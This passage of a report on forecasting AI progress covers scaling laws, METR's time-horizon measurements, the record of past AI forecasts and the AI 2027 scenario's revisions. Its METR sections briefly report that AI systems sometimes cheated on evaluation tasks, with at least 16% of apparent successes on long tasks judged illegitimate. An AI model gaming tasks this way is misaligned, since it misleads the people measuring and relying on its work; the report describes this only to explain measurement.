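Forecasts from AI scaling extend a measured trend, as forecasts of solar prices do, but the trend is several steps away from the milestone. The usual argument has four links:

1. Spending buys computation.
2. More computation and better algorithms lower a model's prediction error, by an amount that follows a scaling law.
3. Models with lower error do better on tests of ability.
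4. Those abilities add up to the milestone, such as AGI or a system that can do an AI researcher's job.

Researchers have measured the first two links in some detail and the third in part. Forecasters mostly assume the fourth.

### From money to lower error

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), counts computing trends, capital investment and scaling laws among the inputs with real predictive value. But the record covers only past spending, and companies can change their plans for future budgets.

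The second link starts from how a language model learns, which is by predicting the next small piece of text (a token). Its loss is a measure of how badly it predicts. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained hundreds of models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that would remain for even a perfect model, because nobody can predict text completely. A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers estimated from their data. They got 1.69 for E, 406 for A, 411 for B, 0.34 for a and 0.28 for b. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens:

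L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training takes computation roughly in proportion to N × D, so ten times the computation pays for about 3.2 times as much of each:

L = 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

The total falls by only 4%, though the part above the floor falls by 29%. An earlier law, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020, had no floor and an exponent of about 0.05 on computation. Under that law, ten times the computation multiplies the loss by:

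10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89

That is a reduction of about 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times (2^20) as much computation. Like the power law used to set ITER's size, these formulas are statistical fits that people extend beyond their data.

Better algorithms have the same effect as extra computation. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate that better algorithms multiply the value of computation by about 3.5 each year. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37, so this is one of the least certain numbers in the argument.

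### From lower error to a milestone

Forecasters can't tell from a loss of 1.86 which jobs a model can do, so they need a second relationship, between computation and ability. Whitfill and colleagues looked for one in two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family differ in size but share training methods, so differences in ability come mainly from computation.

They measured ability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes at a given success rate. Time horizon rose roughly as computation to the power 0.454, so ten times the computation made it 2.8 times as long. After they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its computation, a single slope explained about 95% of the variation within families. But the test covered only two families, the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models, and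 they inferred the Qwen time horizons from other tests.

The exponent shows how much each driver contributes. With computation growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improving 3.5-fold:

doublings a year from computation = 0.454 × log₂ 4.5 ≈ 0.99

doublings a year from algorithms = 0.454 × log₂ 3.5 ≈ 0.82

Together they give one doubling about every 6.6 months. This is close to the seven-month trend in the data because Whitfill and colleagues derived the figure for algorithms from that trend.

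The last link depends on how the milestone is defined. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Measuring computation could not close this 69-year gap, because it comes from the difference between the two definitions.

A narrower milestone is easier to connect to a trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A forecaster could reasonably ask what length of task such a system must be able to finish, though the answer would still be a judgment.

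### What changed after 2024

Until 2024 the argument was mainly about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Then companies began to get large gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes out its reasoning as it attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code. Training then strengthens whatever led to correct answers. These models can also give better answers when they use more computation to reason for longer.

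A model can finish much longer tasks when it can write out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes without written reasoning. With it, the model can finish tasks of about a working week, which is 60 to 160 times as long, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

The loss formula describes text prediction, so it doesn't cover these gains. Forecasters responded by extrapolating task performance directly, which skips the second link and part of the third. Task performance is closer to what they care about, but the loss formula, which researchers had checked across many model sizes, no longer supports their forecasts.

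Part of the speed-up may also be temporary. A company that uses 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning can increase that 50-fold by raising the share to 50%. After that it can at most double the share, and further growth has to come from a larger total. An early-2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted for this reason that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027.

### How METR measures the time horizon

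METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the times for tasks without reliable attempts.
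2. An AI system attempts each task six times, with a computer and tools.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the system cheated.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time, and reads off where it crosses 50% or 80%.

METR (2026) gives a formula for the time horizon at any success rate, which is equivalent to this curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

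The two hours in a 50% time horizon of two hours is the time a person would need for the task, and the system usually finishes much faster. The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance of success varies from task to task. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who knows the code would need less time, so the system's time horizon would be shorter if measured against that employee.

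In 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes. By March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The tasks had become too easy to show differences between the best models, and METR warned in May that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

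*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. On the new set, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

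Time horizons have also been growing faster. The original paper found that they doubled about every seven months from 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 129 days for the period since 2023, with an interval of 104 to 158 days. Faisal reports that the November update found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace, time horizons grow tenfold in a year, so the predicted slowdown has not appeared yet.

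### How far to trust the trend

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their absolute length. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could make every time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but that equals only 1.2 doublings, or about four months of growth at the current pace.

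Other problems could affect the trend itself. METR (2026) had measured how long humans took for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January set. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert.

Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI systems. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours, so some of the early progress may have been less difficult than it looked. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose almost regularly with task length, which is reassuring for recent progress, but the 228 tasks in the analysis give little information about tasks lasting months.

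The largest doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons.

Figures from inside AI companies are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, covers the use of its agents on real research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours and failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). That would put their 50% time horizon at roughly two or three hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks.

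Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons at 80% success. Extrapolated METR values were 33 times those inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. If the gap stayed at 33, real work would lag by:

log₂ 33 ≈ 5 doublings ≈ 18 months at 3.6 months each

Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the lag grow too. But these METR values are estimates from a general index of ability, not direct measurements. Some real tasks may also be impossible for anybody. If more than a fifth of tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect system would have no 80% time horizon.

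### From a time horizon to a date

To get a date, a forecaster chooses a task length that would count as the milestone and divides the distance into doublings. Suppose the milestone needs 50% success on tasks of one working year, about 2,000 hours, and the best systems were at 40 hours in November 2026:

doublings needed = log₂ (2,000 ÷ 40) ≈ 5.6

At 3.6 months each this takes about 20 months. If the task length needed is ten times longer than the forecaster thought, the date moves by:

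log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings

This adds about 12 months at the current pace, or 23 months at the older pace of seven months per doubling.

Reliability matters more. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that failures strike at a constant rate for each minute of a task, much as radioactive atoms decay. A task twice as long then has the square of the chance of success:

chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

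For 99% success:

t = h × ln 0.99 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ h ÷ 69

The 99% time horizon is therefore 1/69 as long as the 50% one, or about six doublings behind. Each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) adds another 3.3 doublings to the gap.

GPT-5 provides a rough check on whether the failure rate is constant. Its 50% time horizon was 137 minutes, so a constant rate predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports a measured value of 25 minutes. Failure rates that differ between tasks would explain the gap, because failures on the hardest tasks lower the success rate even at short lengths. GPT-5 always passes some tasks and always fails others, which fits that explanation.

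METR's curve puts the 99% time horizon further below the 50% one than Ord's does. GPT-5's two values imply a β of about 0.81, which makes the 99% horizon about 280 times shorter than the 50% one, a gap of about eight doublings. Nobody has measured the 99% horizon. METR doesn't report it because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

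The table applies these assumptions to the same starting point.

| Milestone | Doublings | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year tasks, 50% success | 5.6 | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| Ten-year tasks, 50% success | 9.0 | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 |
| One-year tasks, 99% success, constant failure rate | 11.8 | Mid-2030 | Late 2033 |

All six dates start from the same 40 hours, so the spread of more than five years comes entirely from the choice of milestone and pace. The right success rate depends on the work. A system that finds a computer-checkable proof once in a hundred attempts is useful because the checker rejects the other 99, but a system that runs a power station has no such checker to catch its failures.

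These forecasts hold only if computation keeps growing and algorithms keep improving as they have, if the length of tasks AI can complete keeps increasing at the same rate, and if success on METR's tasks carries over to the milestone. If companies cut their spending and the date is missed, the forecast should be classed as untested. But forecasters have to fix the required task length and success rate in advance, or they can explain away any missed date by deciding that the milestone needed longer tasks.

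### If computation grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what happens when the spending condition weakens. They assume that time horizon depends on training computation multiplied by the quality of algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also use computation, and new ideas get harder to find. In the long run algorithms then improve at a rate proportional to the growth in experimental computation, so a slowdown hits both drivers at once:

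growth of time horizon = constant × growth of computation

If the growth rate of computation halves, a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months. A milestone two doublings past the slowdown comes 14 months late, and one ten doublings past it comes almost six years late. Delays are therefore longest for distant milestones and high success rates.

They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth in computation slows from about 2028. The forecast date for AI to complete one-month tasks with 50% success moved from 2029 to 2033. For 80% success, the date was seven years later than the simple trend implied. Allowing for diminishing returns to computation increased the delay for one-week tasks at 50% success from two years to seven.

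By late 2026 part of this model looked out of date. It starts from a constant doubling time of about seven months, and the recent one is close to half that. From a working week to a working month of 167 hours is only about two doublings:

log₂ (167 ÷ 40) × 3.6 months ≈ 7 months

On METR's tasks, the 50% time horizon would then reach one month in mid-2027, before the slowdown begins. If the 80% time horizon stays about 5.5 times shorter than the 50% horizon, as it was for GPT-5, it would reach one month around early 2028. The seven-year delay applied to a slower trend that would still have been far from the milestone in 2028. A slowdown could still delay milestones for tasks longer than a month, or for one-month tasks in real work.

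The other weak assumption is that only computation limits algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little, since halving the growth in computation would then cut the growth in time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI systems that do research could change the result much more, because companies can add them far faster than people. Whitfill and colleagues assume this does not happen, and point out that their model holds only until AI-driven research takes off.

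METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that using AI to do research is already speeding up AI progress. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding is that AI abilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing research probably accounts for most of the speedup. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

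Forecasts also depend on whether AI speeds up AI research, which would bring the dates forward. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. This result and the seven-year delay both follow from assumptions about how much research depends on computation. The Anthropic figures are evidence against the assumption that research depends only on computation, but they can't show how well AI researchers would do if the supply of computation stopped growing quickly.

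### The missing-ingredients objection

Some critics think the fourth link fails however much computation companies buy. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 essay, defines general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly from little data, and puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in 1,000. Its main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that trained on the equivalent of 60,000 years of play to reach a top level in the video game StarCraft II. A professional who had played for 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much.

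On this view, AI also lacks continual learning. People keep learning on the job, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so the model needs new training when the game or the market changes. The essay adds that models can't learn from video as they do from text, and that for skills such as psychotherapy the necessary recordings barely exist. It cites a calculation by Ord that scaling up reinforcement learning by the same amount again would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

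That calculation assumes that methods don't improve. "As much again" means roughly another millionfold increase, which algorithms improving 3.5-fold a year would provide in eleven years without any extra computation. The 3.5-fold estimate is very uncertain and isn't specific to reinforcement learning. Still, it suggests that the further increase would be delayed until after 2032 rather than impossible.

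The essay also asked why no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. This argument is now out of date, because AI systems settled several well-known open problems in mathematics in 2026. Progress also continued despite the lack of continual learning, with the longest measured time horizon rising from about five hours in January 2026 to about a working week in November. Slow learning may matter less for a system that a company trains once and copies millions of times. A model can also keep notes during a task without changing its parameters.

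These answers work best for tasks that a newcomer can do from written instructions, and METR mostly uses such tasks. A good employee gets better over months by learning how a particular company works, and METR's comparison with freelancers leaves that out. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks at Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of ability.

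Judgment may be a second missing ingredient. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because nobody can check the answer quickly. For example, it may take months to learn whether a research direction was the right choice.

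It is unclear whether closing these gaps will take a new idea or only more of the same training. If skill on checkable tasks carries over to judgment, even slowly, forecasters can measure the trend in judgment itself. If a discovery is needed, AI systems doing research may well make it sooner than people would have, but forecasters can't predict when from the growth of computation.

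## How AI forecasts have fared

Researchers were naming dates for AI long before they had a trend in computation to extend. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, 29 years late. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". They still aren't:

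horizon = 1985 − 1965 = 20 years

signed error ≥ 2026 − 1985 = 41 years

error ÷ horizon ≥ 41 ÷ 20 = 205%

Forecasts like these gave the field a reputation for promising too much. Since about 2021, though, AI has passed many tests years before forecasters expected, while most forecasts that it would soon replace workers have failed.

### Counting the failures

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 published dates for human-level AI. More than a third fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, a shorter interval than in the joke that fusion is always 30 years away. The dates also varied widely. They reported that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts and those in older predictions that had already failed.

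The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column about how each person arrived at a date. The spreadsheet had no column for expertise, and they accepted the correction. The error doesn't affect the disagreement among the dates. At most a few can be right, so most of these forecasters will have been wrong whenever human-level AI arrives. The sample probably leans towards early dates, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a forecast.

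In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh studied five predictions in detail. In one, the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which founded the field, expected about ten researchers to make a significant advance in a single summer. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgment.

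Lists of failed predictions make the field look even worse. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists one prediction from each of 23 forecasters since 1950, and all but one named a date that was too early. But a list of missed deadlines is almost bound to show this, because a forecast that is too late doesn't miss its deadline. If somebody predicts an event for 2054 and it happens in 2026, the deadline has been met. To find forecasts that were too late, one has to collect them before anyone knows the outcome.

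### Forecasts of measured ability

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four tests in each of the next four years. The table gives the results after the first year.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
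| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had not expected a score of 52% in mathematics until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly high because the best score in 2021 was about 7%. The only forecast that was too optimistic was for resistance to deliberate tricks, a kind of reliability. One test is not enough to show that reliability improves more slowly than ability, but it also did so in self-driving cars.

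In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters, people with outstanding records on other questions, gave an AI system a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Subject experts gave it an 8.6% chance. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, as AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records.

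The tournament had three other questions about AI tests. Across all four, superforecasters had on average given 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred and experts 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki. If the four outcomes were unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply:

chance of all four = 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

That is three in 100,000, but the outcomes were closely related because better language models raised all the scores. A forecaster who expected the four to succeed or fail together could have put the chance of all four as high as 2.3%. The tournament is therefore evidence of one large surprise about language models rather than four. The superforecasters were not poor at forecasting in general. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they did as well as the experts overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025,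 which covered many subjects.

Surveys of AI researchers cover a longer period. Katja Grace, who found the spreadsheet error, has led four, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) kept almost all the questions from 2016, so the answers are comparable. In 2016 researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The wait until that date fell from 45 years to 38 over the first six years, about as fast as time passed, and then to 24 over the next fourteen months.

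Over the same fourteen months, the date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The wording of the questions didn't change between these two surveys, so it can't explain the move. Sarma and colleagues note that different wording can shift such dates by 10 to 15 years, as much as the 13-year change in the date for outperforming people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate survey from 2019, also found that researchers expected many milestones sooner than they had in 2016, though its questions were worded differently.

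Nobody can yet check the forecasts of when AI will outperform people at everything, but some of the surveys' narrower questions now have answers. The table lists two of them alongside the olympiad forecasts, with the median date for each.

| Forecast | Date | Reached | Signed error | Error ÷ horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey: write a school essay that earns high marks | 2026 | About 2023 | −3 years | −30% |
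| 2022 tournament, experts: olympiad gold | 2030 | 2025 | −5 years | −63% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters: olympiad gold | 2035 | 2025 | −10 years | −77% |
| 2024 survey: solve a major open problem in mathematics | 2054 | 2026 | −28 years | −93% |

The mathematics forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers and concerns problems as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which an American institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. An OpenAI system solved one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it by working with Anthropic's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*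 that the proof runs to 17 million lines in a language that computers can check, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day.

An error of −93% is close to the limit of −100%, because an event can't happen before somebody forecasts it. Errors in the other direction have no limit, so percentages make forecasts that were too slow look better than they are. The ratio between the expected and actual waits is a fairer measure. The researchers expected to wait 30 years and waited about two, so their estimate was about 15 times too long. Simon expected a wait of 20 years, and 61 have already passed, so his estimate was at least three times too short.

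Forecasters who followed AI closely also missed the advance in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027 and a 60% chance by 2040. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

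Todd (2026) has since scored his own forecasts and other people's in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, and that AI experts underestimated it less. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon on METR's tasks to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April.

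Todd gives two reasons for having predicted slower progress than occurred. Progress had sped up in 2024, and forecasters who weren't sure it would last often chose a figure halfway between the old pace and the new one. Todd had also misread low scores. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives 10% after another 18 months, while doubling every six months gives 32%. Doubling has to stop before 100%, but it predicted scores better when a test was new.

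Some forecasts expected AI to improve faster than it did. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt explained why one very fast scenario had not happened. He had seen reasonable arguments that the 50% time horizon might reach eight hours by then, but the best system reached a little over two. Better systems probably passed eight hours early in 2026. Forecasters also overestimated AI scores on a popular coding test in 2025. They did better on a test of AI research skills, where they expected AI to close most of the gap with the best human score that year. By May a model had passed the median human expert, according to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025).

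### Forecasts of use and of replaced workers

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", then added that it might take ten. The five years ended in 2021 and the ten in November 2026. AI Forecast Ledger grades the forecast as missed.

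Hinton had based his forecast about jobs on a claim about what AI would be able to do. By 2021 some programs matched specialists at reading particular kinds of scan, but none could do a radiologist's whole job. His forecast about jobs was less accurate. The radiology department at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, grew by more than half between 2016 and 2025. A hospital that had followed his advice in 2016 would now be short of radiologists. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had been talking only about analysing images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

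Sam Altman's forecast of January 2025 was more cautious. He wrote that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they might "materially change the output of companies". An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. AI Forecast Ledger grades this forecast as missed too, but it could hardly fail because it said "may", and it was partly right. Agents for consumers, such as one that OpenAI released in July 2025, struggled to find users. But by September, Anthropic's coding agent was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Agents had therefore joined the workforce in programming, though any change in the output of companies in general was too small to see.

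In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, forecast that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" within three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve. He didn't say whose code, but that October he said the 90% figure was true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. If he meant only those companies, the forecast came true on time or about a month late. If he meant all software, it was wrong, since many programmers were still writing most of their code themselves in September 2025.

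The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of what AI adds. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) describes an October 2026 study of coding agents in which programmers produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review the code. Amodei's forecast could therefore come true without companies releasing more software.

These three forecasts are famous partly because they failed, so they can't show how often executives are wrong. The Ledger's wider record is hardly a better sample. It covers 11 prominent forecasts, of which five had been settled by September 2026, and only one of those succeeded. Todd looked at more forecasts and concluded that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months generally took six to 18. That is a delay of at most a year, but as a share of the original forecast it is up to 200%, which is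 as bad as most of the self-driving promises.

Outsiders underestimated how much people would use AI. Most members of the expert panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. In October, however, reports put OpenAI's revenue $20 billion below its own earlier projections. A business can therefore beat outsiders' forecasts while missing its own, which it has a reason to set high when raising money.

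Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd counts that as correct. The failed forecasts in this group came mainly from people who assumed that once AI could do a task, such as reading scans, the job would disappear.

### "AI 2027" and its revisions

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a month-by-month scenario. In it, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence, far beyond human ability, arrives by the end of the year. The group's founder, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote an earlier scenario in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that the earlier scenario reads like a slightly garbled history of the years that followed, but the blog's author helped write "AI 2027", so this isn't an independent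 judgment.

The title *AI 2027* led many readers to treat 2027 as a firm prediction. The authors were never confident of it, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*. They had chosen roughly the most likely year, which comes before the median when a forecast allows for a small chance of very long delays. The table follows Kokotajlo's median.

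| Forecast made | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Human-level AI | About 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines both of the later milestones by what an AI company would choose. An automated coder exists once a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher exists once the company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team in the world without AI. The group's dates became slightly earlier in August, and the move that month from mid-2028 to the end of 2028 reflected the switch to the second, harder milestone rather than a delay.

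The dates moved later during 2025 mainly because the group built a new model, in which AI sped up research less before it could do all the programming. Progress had also been slower than in the scenario. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July after more data came in. If something moves at a fraction of the expected pace, every date comes late by a fixed share of its horizon:

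error ÷ horizon at 65% = 1 ÷ 0.65 − 1 ≈ 54%

error ÷ horizon at 75% = 1 ÷ 0.75 − 1 ≈ 33%

At 75%, the events that the scenario puts between January and December 2027 would run from August 2027 to about November 2028.

Results on individual measures varied widely around the 65%. The scenario predicted that the best score on a coding test would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. For September 2026, the scenario gave the leading company revenue of $38 billion, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Time horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace of the published trajectory, which contained an error, and at 1.04 times the pace of the trajectory that was meant to be published.

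The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the categories. If they had averaged the individual predictions, the February figure would have been 75%, or 84% using the median. To their credit, they chose the less flattering method when grading their own work.

In November 2026 the forecast dates moved sharply earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's study of the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

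凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives METR's figures in more detail. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on a combined index of tests, and since October 2025 they had gained about 29, or 1.9 times as many. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Putting the two together gives the figure that Lifland and colleagues used:

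speed due to AI = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7 times the old pace

Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. The authors had lowered their estimate of this effect in 2025, and they turned out to have underestimated it.

The case for moving the dates depends heavily on the 1.9, which ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were. At 2.9, the speed due to AI would be about 2.5 times the old pace, but at 1.1 it would be only 1.08 times, and there would be little reason to move the dates. METR also labelled the 80% a guess, and the public version of its report leaves out the evidence that growth in computation can't explain the change.

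The group's simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and its full model, using only the runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. But most of these methods use either the METR figure or data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the revision goes in the right direction but too far, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks much of the evidence had been available for months.

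His complaint suggests a general test. A forecaster who knows which way the next revision will go should make it now, so the revisions of a good forecast should go in both directions. ITER's start date has only ever moved later. The dates from the AI Futures Project moved later in 2025 and then earlier three times in a row in 2026. If each revision were equally likely to go either way:

chance that three revisions all go the same way = 2 × 0.5³ = 25%

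So the run is only weak evidence that the group was updating too slowly. Its members also want companies to pause, and an early date helps their case, but they published later dates when their model produced them.

### General ability cannot be scored yet

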